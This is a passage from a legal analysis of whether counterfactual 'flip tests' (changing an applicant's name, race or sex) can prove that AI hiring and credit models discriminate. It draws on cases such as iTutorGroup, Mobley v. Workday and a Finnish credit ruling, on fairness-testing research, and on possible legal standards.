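Without that record, repeated runs alone cannot show what would have happened, so the case may depend on who has the burden of proof. In a but-for claim, that is A. If a court accepts a name that raises the risk of rejection from 40% to 60% as a motivating factor, the employer must prove its same-decision defence, that it would have rejected A anyway.

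## How courts and tribunals have treated such evidence

The two cases closest to applicant A's needed no experts. In the American case, a rejected applicant reportedly applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. That case settled without a ruling on discrimination. In the Finnish case, a tribunal ruled on whether a credit score that openly depended on sex and language was discriminatory.

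### A second application with a later birth date

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued it in 2022 under the federal age discrimination statute. According to K-12 Dive, the agency's complaint described an applicant who gave her real birth date and received an immediate rejection. About a day later she applied again with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

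The applicant had in effect run an all-else-equal flip test on her own application. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. A fixed rule like that always gives the same decision for the same application, so one rerun is enough to expose it. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint alleged only this automatic cut-off, although several news reports called it an AI case. The alleged rule would also have rejected a woman of 57 but not a man of 57, so changing the sex on that woman's application would have flipped the decision too.

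No court decided whether the allegations were true. iTutorGroup denied them and argued that its tutors might not be employees under the statute. The parties settled through a *Consent Decree* (2023) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, without findings of fact or any admission of wrongdoing. The company agreed to pay $365,000. It had stopped hiring American tutors, but if it resumes, it may not screen applicants by age or sex, or ask for a birth date before making a job offer. It must also interview the applicants it allegedly rejected because of age, according to the EEOC's announcement.

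A could cite the case to show that a rerun can persuade a regulator to act, but not as precedent for the claim that a flip proves discrimination.

### Sex and language in a Finnish credit score

In July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. The man, a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated area, asked the company to justify its decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took his case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

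Svea Ekonomi's statistical model used sex, age, language and place of residence, and the company did not assess the man's own finances. Commentators on the decision report that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce its order. The EDPB's official notice, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, confirms that decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018, prohibited the company from repeating the procedure.

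The tribunal could tell without a flip test that the model used sex and language, because both were inputs. Comparing the applicant with a woman or a Swedish speaker also showed that each characteristic decided the outcome in this case. A's employer has no field for race in its model, so she would have to argue that a model that lowers her score based on her name is also using race. The Finnish decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it went against a lender that had judged one person by group statistics.

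FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, cites the decision in its guidance to banks. It holds banks responsible for ensuring that their credit decisions are lawful, even when a credit agency assesses the customer.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. By his account, he sent more than 100 job applications to employers that relied on Workday's AI tools, and every one ended in rejection. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday replies that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers make the decisions.

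In her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin found that Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent.

Workday has since tried to get other parts of the case dismissed. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true, as Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In March 2026 Lin rejected the argument that the federal age statute does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reports. By July, Workday had failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on disparate-impact claims under that statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

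Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, set out what Lin decided in June 2026. The claims now stand as follows:

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Race: disparate impact on Black applicants, under Title VII | Proceeding |
| Sex, under Title VII | Proceeding |
| Age: disparate impact, under the federal age statute | Proceeding, with more than 15,000 people opted in |
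| Disability, including the use of signs such as medical leave as a proxy for illness | Proceeding |
| Race, sex and age, under California law | Proceeding |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024 |
| Race: disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed in June 2026 because the plaintiff had no permission to add it |
| Workday's liability as an employer for screening its own applicants | Struck out in June 2026 because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |

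Lin has not ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. The plaintiffs asked her in September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and, in the same filings, asked her to break up the group of people suing over age discrimination. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

A claimant must show that the model processed her application before she can rely on a flip test. In the Workday case, a person belongs to the group bringing the age claim only if the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence of this for most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

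The company also makes its own counterfactual argument. It says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because rejected applicants are the most likely to join a lawsuit. They would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the features had greatly increased rejections at the first group.

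The reported rulings do not depend on a flip test. An expert with access to the scoring system could remove Morehouse from Mobley's résumé, or replace it with a college of similar standing, and check whether his score changed. A different score would show that the college affected it, and testing several other colleges would help separate the effect of race from that of academic reputation. The test would not show whether Workday intended to discriminate, the issue on which Lin dismissed the disparate treatment claim.

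### Grants flagged by ChatGPT

*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* is a discrimination ruling in which officials used a language model, but the model's input was not anyone's race or sex. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Investigators from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), who led the cuts, admitted using ChatGPT in their search, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* adds that they asked it which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion without telling it how they defined the term.

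On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grant recipients without a trial (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She held that cancelling their grants violated free speech and equal protection and that no statute authorized it. MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that disqualifying grants because they dealt with race, ethnicity or sex required strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and that the government failed it.

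The grants' subjects were distinct from the recipients' protected characteristics. A white historian could have lost a grant for a study of Black soldiers while a Black historian kept one for a study of Roman law. If a tester had changed "Black soldiers" to "soldiers" in a project description and ChatGPT had changed its answer, the flip would have shown that the project's subject affected the answer, but it would not have shown that the historian's race did.

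A can use the ruling for the narrower point that the officials could not avoid responsibility by having software apply their criterion. By analogy, an employer that tells a model to find people who will fit in with an all-white team would be responsible for the results. The analogy is weaker if the employer gave a neutral instruction and the model learned by itself to mark down certain names, because the DOGE investigators chose what to look for.

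### Getting access to the system

An applicant cannot run a flip test on her own application unless she can query the model. In American federal courts, litigants can ask through discovery to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" material that the other side controls. A flip test needs only queries, so her expert would not need the source code, which should reduce the employer's costs and its concerns about trade secrets. But she normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before she gets discovery, and she may need discovery to find the facts that would support her claim.

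Mobley's lawyers asked instead for Workday's own tests and its customers' applicant data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused both requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the company said it ran the tests to get legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh notes that the privilege covered the underlying data, the code and the results.

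The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in a fact sheet. Beeler disagreed because the company had only mentioned that the tests existed, and had done so outside the litigation. In June a Workday spokesperson told reporters that the company "rigorously" tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A company can therefore reassure the public about its testing while withholding the results from the people suing it. Courts will generally make it disclose those results if it wants to use them at trial, because a party cannot rely on privileged material while withholding it.

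Attorney-client privilege does not prevent claimants from running their own flip test. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The score a model gives a claimant's application under another name is such a fact, though the claimant would still need a way to query the model.

Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for the applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Some of those customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. She encouraged the parties to find a solution together. A's lawyers could face the same difficulty if her employer holds her application and a vendor runs the model, since they would have to get the application from one company and access to the model from the other.

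The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on the race and sex of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so Beeler thought the reports could show whether the company knew about possible disparities.

Public employers must also provide due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers faced dismissal partly because of scores from a vendor's secret algorithm. A federal judge let their due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The judge accepted that the vendor could keep its trade secrets, but a school district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The case then settled.

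### A European right to know what would have changed the result

An applicant in the EU can demand some of this information without suing for discrimination. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. She asked how the assessment worked. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

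The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company responsible for the assessment must explain which of the person's data it used and how. The explanation must be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the result of a flip test.

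The ruling is of limited help to A because it does not clearly let her choose which changes to her data her employer reports. The employer could truthfully tell her that two more years of work would have raised her score from 57 to 61, or that another name would have done so. Both statements explain how different data would have changed the result, but only the one about her name reveals possible discrimination. She could ask specifically about her name if the model used it. If the model had received only her district, the ruling would not entitle her to know how applicants of another race fared.

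A company that claims its explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at risk.

The right also applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, A could argue that her score was the decision if the recruiter almost always followed the scores.

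In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law gave a rejected applicant no right to learn whom the employer had hired, though a refusal to disclose anything could count in her favour. The Court had gone further in *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), holding that if a pay system was completely opaque and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An employer that cannot or will not explain its hiring model risks similar treatment.

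British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it, because the Court decided it after the United Kingdom had left the EU. The British version of the GDPR contains the same right to meaningful information.

### Keeping the version that made the decision

Even a claimant with full access needs the version that rejected her, because its replacement may treat her name differently.

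EEOC rules require American employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for one year, and to keep everything relevant to a complaint until the case ends. Nobody has settled whether a model counts as a hiring record. California's clearer rules, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customize it for the employer, but the rules do not plainly require keeping a working copy of the model.

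The duty to preserve evidence also arises when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company then carelessly loses electronic evidence, a federal court may order measures to repair the harm. The court may tell a jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. An employer that routinely updated its model before A complained would probably face no penalty. An employer that rents a language model may be unable to keep the old version, because the provider decides when to withdraw it.

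As soon as A suspects discrimination, she should therefore ask the employer to preserve the version of the model it used, along with the instructions, settings, job description, cut-off, random numbers and her application. The settings matter because a test of one customer's set-up may not show how another's works. Workday says in its filings that two firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

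Her expert can check that a preserved copy of the model matches the original by rerunning old applications and comparing the results with the recorded scores. If the copy got 3% of the scores wrong, a random sample of 100 would usually include at least one mismatch. If the model's answers vary from run to run, exact matches can't be expected, so the expert would compare rejection rates over many runs.

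### Experts and machine-generated evidence

Expert testimony about a flip test must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in American federal courts. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the expert relied on enough facts, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether others can test a method, whether it has undergone peer review, how often it errs and whether experts generally accept it.

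A simple name swap meets these standards well. The employer's expert can repeat it, and both sides can use the noise floor to estimate part of the error rate. The employer's stronger objections would be to the choice of names or the match between the tested and deployed systems. A knock-on test would be harder to defend because its result can depend on which of two plausible equations the expert chose.

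A discrimination case can also fail because of careless data. In *EEOC v. Freeman* (2015), the agency claimed that an employer's background checks harmed Black applicants. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of the agency's expert because his analysis omitted relevant applicants and contained many errors. An expert who tested A's application with the wrong job description would invite the same objection.

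In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. A published audit that found lower scores for Black applicants under one version of a model could support A's case, but a judge could exclude an expert's opinion that relied on the audit alone to conclude that her name caused her rejection.

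A claimant might try to save money by submitting two printouts, one showing 57 and the other 61, without an expert. She would still have to authenticate them by showing where they came from and that the rerun worked properly. A proposed Rule 707 would also require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability standards, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence presented by an expert. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

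The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027 under the rule-making timetable.

It is also unclear how the proposed rule would apply to A's printouts. A party who offers a program's finding that two documents have the same author needs that finding to be correct. But A is trying to prove what the model would have done with another name on her application, and its score of 61 could prove that even if it was a terrible prediction of her job performance. She could therefore argue that only the rerun has to be reliable. A judge may still want an expert to explain why the rerun was reliable.

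### Whether testers may sue

Kim and Eisler want testers to be able to sue after sending fictitious applications. Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which requires a real injury. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that no apartments were available while telling a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she did not want an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about housing.

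Courts disagree about testers who apply for jobs. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let two Black testers sue under Title VII, even though they would not have taken the receptionist job they applied for. It rejected their claims under section 1981 because they never intended to make a contract. Another appeals court ruled against employment testers in 1994, before the current version of Title VII applied to such claims.

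In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court did not resolve whether testers have standing to sue. The plaintiff, a disabled woman who checked whether hotel websites described their accessibility, withdrew her claims, and the Court dismissed the case as moot. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court had required plaintiffs to show concrete harm, not just a breach of a statute. That requirement makes it harder to sue over a fictitious applicant, because no real person was rejected.

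Testers also risk breaking a hiring website's terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles to test such sites for discrimination. A federal judge held that breaking the terms would not by itself be a crime under the main federal computer-hacking statute, although a website might still sue for breach of contract.

The EU Court of Justice also held in *Kratzer* (C-423/15, 2016) that equality law does not protect someone who applies for a job only to gain the status of an applicant and claim compensation. A real applicant avoids these problems. She wanted the job and was rejected, so she has standing, and the renamed applications need only be evidence in her case. The EEOC did not need a tester with standing in the iTutorGroup case either, because Congress has authorized the agency to sue in its own name.

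## Whether a model that almost always flips can be defended in law

If an applicant's expert tries enough changes to her application, one of them may well reverse her rejection. The same could be true of almost everyone the model rejects, which suggests an argument with a drastic conclusion:

1. If changing a person's race or sex reverses a decision, the decision is unlawful discrimination.
2. For nearly every decision an AI model makes, some change of race or sex would reverse it.
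3. So nearly every decision an AI model makes is unlawful discrimination.

*Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, nearly asserts the opening premise. It holds that we can "deduce disparate treatment" if changing the protected characteristic changes the outcome, all else being equal. An American employer can reply that nobody intended the difference, or that the tester changed a name and not a race. British and EU courts don't rely on the but-for test alone, although Weerts and colleagues note that it matches the vast majority of outcomes in direct discrimination cases. A court that accepts the premise must still be persuaded that nearly every decision can flip, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

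### An input that flips and an applicant whose decision flips

"This model flips" can mean that changing race or sex alters the outcome for at least one possible input, or that it alters the outcome for the person who is suing. The first is much easier to show, because the input doesn't have to describe a real person.

Computer scientists have written many programs that search for such inputs. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to generate as many as possible. It starts with real records and alters fields other than race or sex until a change in either flips the result. Developers can use these inputs to retrain a model. But the number found depends on how well the program searches, so it doesn't show how many applicants the model treats differently.

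In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) searched for flips in 25 small neural networks that predict people's income, their response to a bank's marketing or their credit risk. Their program, PyCT, takes a record from the dataset and treats the protected field as an unknown. It works out which conditions sent the record along its path through the network, and a solver looks for a value of the field that would send it along a different path. If the new value changes the outcome, PyCT has found a flip.

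PyCT found a flip in 23 of the 25 networks, after trying up to 1,500 records on each. An earlier program called Fairify found flips in 19, including one network where PyCT found none, so 24 of the 25 can flip for at least one person. But when the researchers drew records at random and changed the protected field at random, only between 0% and 2.5% of outcomes flipped. The random test found no flips in four of the bank marketing networks. PyCT found one in each of those four, but in one network only after trying 590 records.

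Their second program, PyFair, joins two copies of a network that receive the same record except for the protected fields, and searches for any record on which the copies disagree. It found such a record for 15 of 17 networks, and also for each of three networks that developers had retrained to reduce bias. Retraining had reduced the share of sampled outcomes that flipped, from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%. A legal test that rejected any model with even one flipping input would treat the original and retrained networks alike, and employers would gain no legal protection by removing most of the flips.

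A failed search doesn't prove that a model is fair, either. Huang and colleagues altered five networks so that the protected field could not affect the outcome, but PyFair proved this for only two of them within half an hour.

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, used a program called HyFair to find the records whose scores vary most when only the protected characteristics change. In a census network with 90 combinations of those characteristics, the worst records got 19 clearly different scores. That is a serious fault, but on average only about four of the 2,245 flipping inputs HyFair found were that bad, and some of the networks they tested showed little or no disparity. Different scores also don't always lead to different decisions, because several can fall on the same side of the cut-off.

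*FairQuant* (2024) divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to prove, for each one, that changing the protected characteristic cannot change the outcome. It might establish, for example, that a network is fair for at least 80% of possible inputs. If applicant A's record lies in a region where the proof succeeds, the decision about her cannot flip. But the 80% is a share of possible inputs, not of applicants, so a region that contains no real applicants, such as 19-year-olds with 30 years' experience, could count as much as one that contains many.

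Tests on individual candidates give a better idea of how many decisions can flip. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes nine altered versions of 500 applications. Each alteration moved between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates into or out of the top ten. The total share of candidates who moved was about 3% if the same ones moved every time and at most about 26% if different ones did, so most candidates' decisions did not flip under any of the alterations.

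Some models come closer to always flipping. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, trained networks in the ordinary way with age, race or sex among the inputs. Changing the recorded sex flipped about 4% of outcomes in a census network, 36% in a network that predicted patients' deaths, and 74% in one that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam.

### Why more changes mean more flips

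A model can also have flippable decisions without using race at all. Suppose an employer's software ignores the application and tosses a fair coin. A tester submits six versions of an application, each suggesting a different group. Morla and colleagues give the chance of a mixed result, with at least one acceptance and one rejection, as

1 − π^k − (1 − π)^k

where π is the chance of acceptance and k is the number of versions. The two terms subtracted are the chances that all the versions succeed and that all of them fail. With π = 0.5 and k = 6, the result is 1 − 1/64 − 1/64, or 97%. An applicant whom the coin has just rejected has the same 97% chance that at least one of the other five versions will succeed.

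Hiring by coin toss would be foolish, but it treats nobody worse because of race. A very high share of decisions can therefore be flippable without any discrimination.

Rarer flips also add up when a tester tries many changes. In their statistical tests, Basu and Chakraborty treat a flip rate of up to 5% as consistent with errors in reading the model's answers. If each change had an independent 5% chance of flipping a decision, 60 changes would flip about 95% of decisions at least once (1 − 0.95^60). A tester could easily reach 60 by trying 30 names with the answer options in two different orders.

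| Changes tried | Decisions that flip at least once, if flips are independent | If the same applicants flip every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

The last column describes a model that always gives the same score to the same input and flips only for applicants near the cut-off. If no name adds more than four points, Applicant B, who scored 40 when he needed 60, will not reach the shortlist however many names the tester tries. Most language models probably fall between the two columns, because chance affects some applicants' results much more than others'.

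With a fixed scoring model, a longer search finds more real flips and creates no false ones. Barach says this of his own audit, which flags a decision only when the tester has an altered input that changes the outcome. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a longer search also finds more flips that happen by chance. If A's expert tried 60 names and reported only the one that flipped the decision, the employer could fairly ask about the other 59. Running that name and A's own another 100 times each would show whether the flip was luck.

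The kind of change matters as well as the number. The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from a candidate's position in the list. If an applicant would have succeeded had the model read her application first, she has a good complaint about the model's quality, but not about discrimination.

### Models that cannot flip

A scoring model that never receives race, like the bank's model that used only finances and home district, cannot flip when only race is changed, so not every model flips. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that leaving out race and sex does not rule out disparate treatment, for instance when an algorithm favours men because customers prefer them. But a claimant would need evidence other than an all-else-equal flip to prove it.

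Zhang and Sun's method keeps the protected field during training and still prevents flips. It starts with a network whose outputs barely depend on its inputs. A verification program can prove this network fair for every possible input. During training, the software randomly replaces some people's recorded race, sex or age with another value. It chooses the replacement rate so that whatever the network might learn from the field cancels out on average.

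In tests of the method on six datasets, changing the protected characteristic altered no outcomes. Average accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.2%, although on the records used to predict reoffending it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Part of the proof concerns the expected effect of each training step, so an employer that relied on the proof in court would be wise to test the finished network too. Deleting the protected field before training would be a simpler way to get the same invariance.

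These results weaken an employer's claim that flips are unavoidable when using AI. If a competitor can build an almost equally accurate model whose decisions never flip when the sex field changes, the employer will struggle to explain why its own model's decisions flip for 74% of people.

The guarantee is much harder to extend to text, which can reveal race or sex in many places. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with models that write open-ended answers. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, or read alike but make different assumptions about the person. Sometimes the answer should depend on the person's sex, as it may in medicine, so developers cannot simply train the model to ignore it everywhere.

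Demir and colleagues also found that a standard method of training language models improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The method uses a second model, called a reward model, to grade answers, and the one they used gave the same answer a higher grade when the prompt described a white or male person. They then trained a model on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, rewarding it for answering both equally well. They graded both answers under the same prompt so that the reward model's bias would not distort the comparison.

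This narrowed the gaps without lowering the overall quality of the answers. The model could still treat a particular applicant differently, even if the two sets of answers earn the same average grade.

A hiring tool that answers only yes or no avoids the difficulty of comparing long answers. Deleting names and pronouns also prevents swaps of them from changing the tool's answer, though other signals of race remain.

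None of these methods prevents flips under a knock-on change. In the example of A's career gap, the model ignored names, yet A scored 57 and the male twin that one expert constructed for her scored 61. To prevent that flip, the model would have to ignore or correct for everything that sex influences, including work experience. A useful model can hardly do that, so the claim that "nearly every model flips" is most plausible for knock-on changes. But existing law on disparate treatment does not compare a person with a twin changed in this way.

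### Why a claimant needs her own flip

The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section makes it unlawful to refuse to hire "any individual" because of that individual's race or sex. An invented record that flips is not an individual whom an employer refused to hire. If PyFair found such a record for the model that rejected A, A could use it as evidence that the model responds to race. She would still have to connect it to her own application, by showing that the decision about her flips too or by arguing that race was a motivating factor in her score.

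The focus on individuals also limits how the employer can respond. Suppose a model keeps 40 Black applicants off the shortlist because of their race, and 40 white applicants off it because of theirs. The flips cancel out in the averages, so an audit that compares group totals finds nothing wrong, but all 80 applicants may still have legal claims.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar balancing argument in *Manhart*. The employer charged women 14.84% more for their pensions than comparable men and argued that the sexes were treated equally overall, because women drew their pensions for longer. The Court answered that a woman who died early had received smaller pay cheques and would never get the money back.

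In *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this principle, by five votes to four, to a promotion test that Black candidates failed more often than white candidates. The state went on to promote 22.9% of the Black candidates and only 13.5% of the white ones, but the Court wrote that Congress never gave employers "license to discriminate against some employees" just because they treat others in the same group well.

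*Teal* supports A less securely than *Manhart* does, because it concerned disparate impact. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that employees who rely on group figures to prove their case should have to accept group figures in reply. His objection doesn't apply to a claim of disparate treatment, in which, he wrote, "the individual is at the forefront throughout". The federal government's recent attack on disparate impact also threatens *Teal* more than *Manhart*, which would survive even if disparate-impact claims disappeared. Morenoff (2026) calls the constitutional analysis in the Justice Department's June opinion "admirable" but thinks the opinion fails to reconcile the statute's text with any continued disparate-impact liability.

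An employer could cite a footnote in *Teal*, where the Court wrote that Title VII's provision on refusing to hire, if it stood alone, might support looking only at overall results. But *Manhart* applied the same provision and called its focus on the individual "unambiguous".

Balanced flips can still matter as evidence. Under *Teal*, a racially balanced workforce may help an employer rebut an inference that it discriminated on purpose. If about as many flips favour each group, the employer can also argue that A lost the place because of chance or a quirk of her name rather than her race. But it cannot concede that race was the reason and defend itself by pointing out that other Black applicants gained.

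### Defences to disparate treatment

Once A has proved disparate treatment, her employer has few defences. Title VII allows an employer to select by sex, religion or national origin where that is a genuine requirement of the job, such as casting a woman to play a female role. It has no such exception for race. The employer also cannot plead cost. The Supreme Court noted in *Manhart* that Title VII contains no general defence for charging one sex more because its members cost more.

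A model that tests applicants' abilities might qualify for a provision that lets employers use professionally developed ability tests, as long as the tests are not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". A's employer did not design its model to mark down Black applicants, but it arguably uses the model to do so. *Teal* read "used" broadly, and held that a test unrelated to the job could fall outside the provision even if nobody designed it to disadvantage anyone. That reading could be applied only by analogy to a model that mixes useful predictions with a four-point deduction for a name.

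British and EU law also allow genuine occupational requirements. Unlike with other characteristics, an employer can justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A model whose decisions flip when the applicant's age changes is therefore easier to defend there than one that responds to race, but the employer would have to justify the particular way the model had learned to use age.

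### Whether "people are no better" is a defence

Experiments suggest that human recruiters flip too. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent each employer two résumés with white names and two with Black names. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.7% of the time, and those with Black names 6.5%. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. About 8% called more of the applicants with white names, and 3.5% called more of those with Black names.

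These figures do not give a flip rate comparable to a model's, because the résumés sent to each employer also differed in other ways and no employer judged the same résumé under two names. They do suggest that the argument about universal flips goes too far. If a single flipping input were enough to make a model unlawful, the same reasoning would presumably make every recruiter unlawful, and courts have never reasoned that way. They require each claimant to prove what happened to her. This is easier to prove when a model made the decision, but that does not excuse the model.

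For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found the 2.1-point gap in contact rates. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An employer that says "people are no better" would therefore have to specify which people, because recruiters at some companies show much smaller gaps than recruiters at others.

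Even an employer with good data about its own recruiters would not have a defence to A's claim. She compares how the model treated her application with how it treated the same application under another name. The recruiter who used to do the job might also have rejected her, but that doesn't affect the comparison. Likewise, a recruiter accused of bias could not escape liability by showing that a colleague was more biased.

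Comparing the model with human recruiters can help the employer on other issues. If the employer adopted the model because a trial found smaller racial gaps than its recruiters produced, A will find it hard to show that the employer chose the model in order to harm Black applicants. In a disparate-impact case, a claimant might propose returning to human recruiters as the less discriminatory alternative. Evidence that the recruiters reject more Black applicants than the model does would defeat that proposal, but not a proposal to keep the model and hide applicants' names from it.

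### When the argument works

| What "the decision flips" means | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model flips for some possible input | The model can respond to race or sex, but no particular applicant has proved her case |
| An applicant's result changed once in many runs of a variable model | Little, unless repeated runs show that the name changes her chance of rejection |
| The result changes only after the tester also rewrites schooling or work history | Usually no disparate treatment, though perhaps support for a disparate-impact claim |
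| A fixed model reverses her rejection when only her recorded race or sex changes | A strong case of direct discrimination in Britain, and of disparate treatment in the United States if the court accepts that using the model is intentional |

Showing that most of its other decisions also flip would not help the employer in the last row. Suppose it used a model like the bar-exam network to reject 1,000 women, 600 of whom would have succeeded if their records had said "male". Those 600 rejections are very hard to defend. The other 400 women would have been rejected either way, so the employer did not unlawfully deny them a place, and they could at most win the limited remedies available when sex was only a motivating factor.

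A court might hesitate to impose liability on that scale, as the Court did in *Manhart*. Pension funds across the country had relied on separate life-expectancy tables for men and women. The Court held the practice unlawful for the future but refused to order refunds, which it feared would be "devastating". An employer whose model flips hundreds of decisions could ask for the same leniency, but its case would be weaker. The pension funds' administrators could reasonably have believed that their plans were lawful, whereas an employer that could have found the flips by rerunning its own model has less excuse for being surprised by them. The Court also stressed that claimants who prove discrimination should normally receive back pay.

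## Standards of individual fairness that courts could adopt

A court that wanted a single test for AI decisions could choose from at least six, though none is settled law in this area. Three draw on existing law about causation and statistics, two come from computer science, and one shifts the burden of proof to whoever used the model.

The table applies these standards to two applicants, with a cut-off of 60. Applicant A scores 57 under her own name and 61 under the other name, and applicant B scores 40 and 44. The last column covers the version of A's case in which the model samples its answers and rejects her in 60% of runs under her own name and 40% under the other.

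| Rule | Applicant A | Applicant B | Sampled version of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-flip rule: changing race or sex alone must not change the outcome | Breach | No breach | A matter of luck: one pair of runs flips 52% of the time |
| Noise rule: the change must not move results by more than chance would | Breach | Breach if scores count | With 100 runs per name, a breach at two standard deviations but not at three |
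| Causation rule: the characteristic more likely than not changed this person's outcome | Wins | Loses | Wins if the runs are independent (60%), but the true figure could be 33% to 100% |
| Causation rule with proportional damages | Full damages | Nothing | A third of her loss or more |
| Similarity rule: similar people must get similar results | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Pathways rule: a characteristic may affect a decision only through permitted factors | Breach | Breach if scores count | Breach if the rule compares probabilities |
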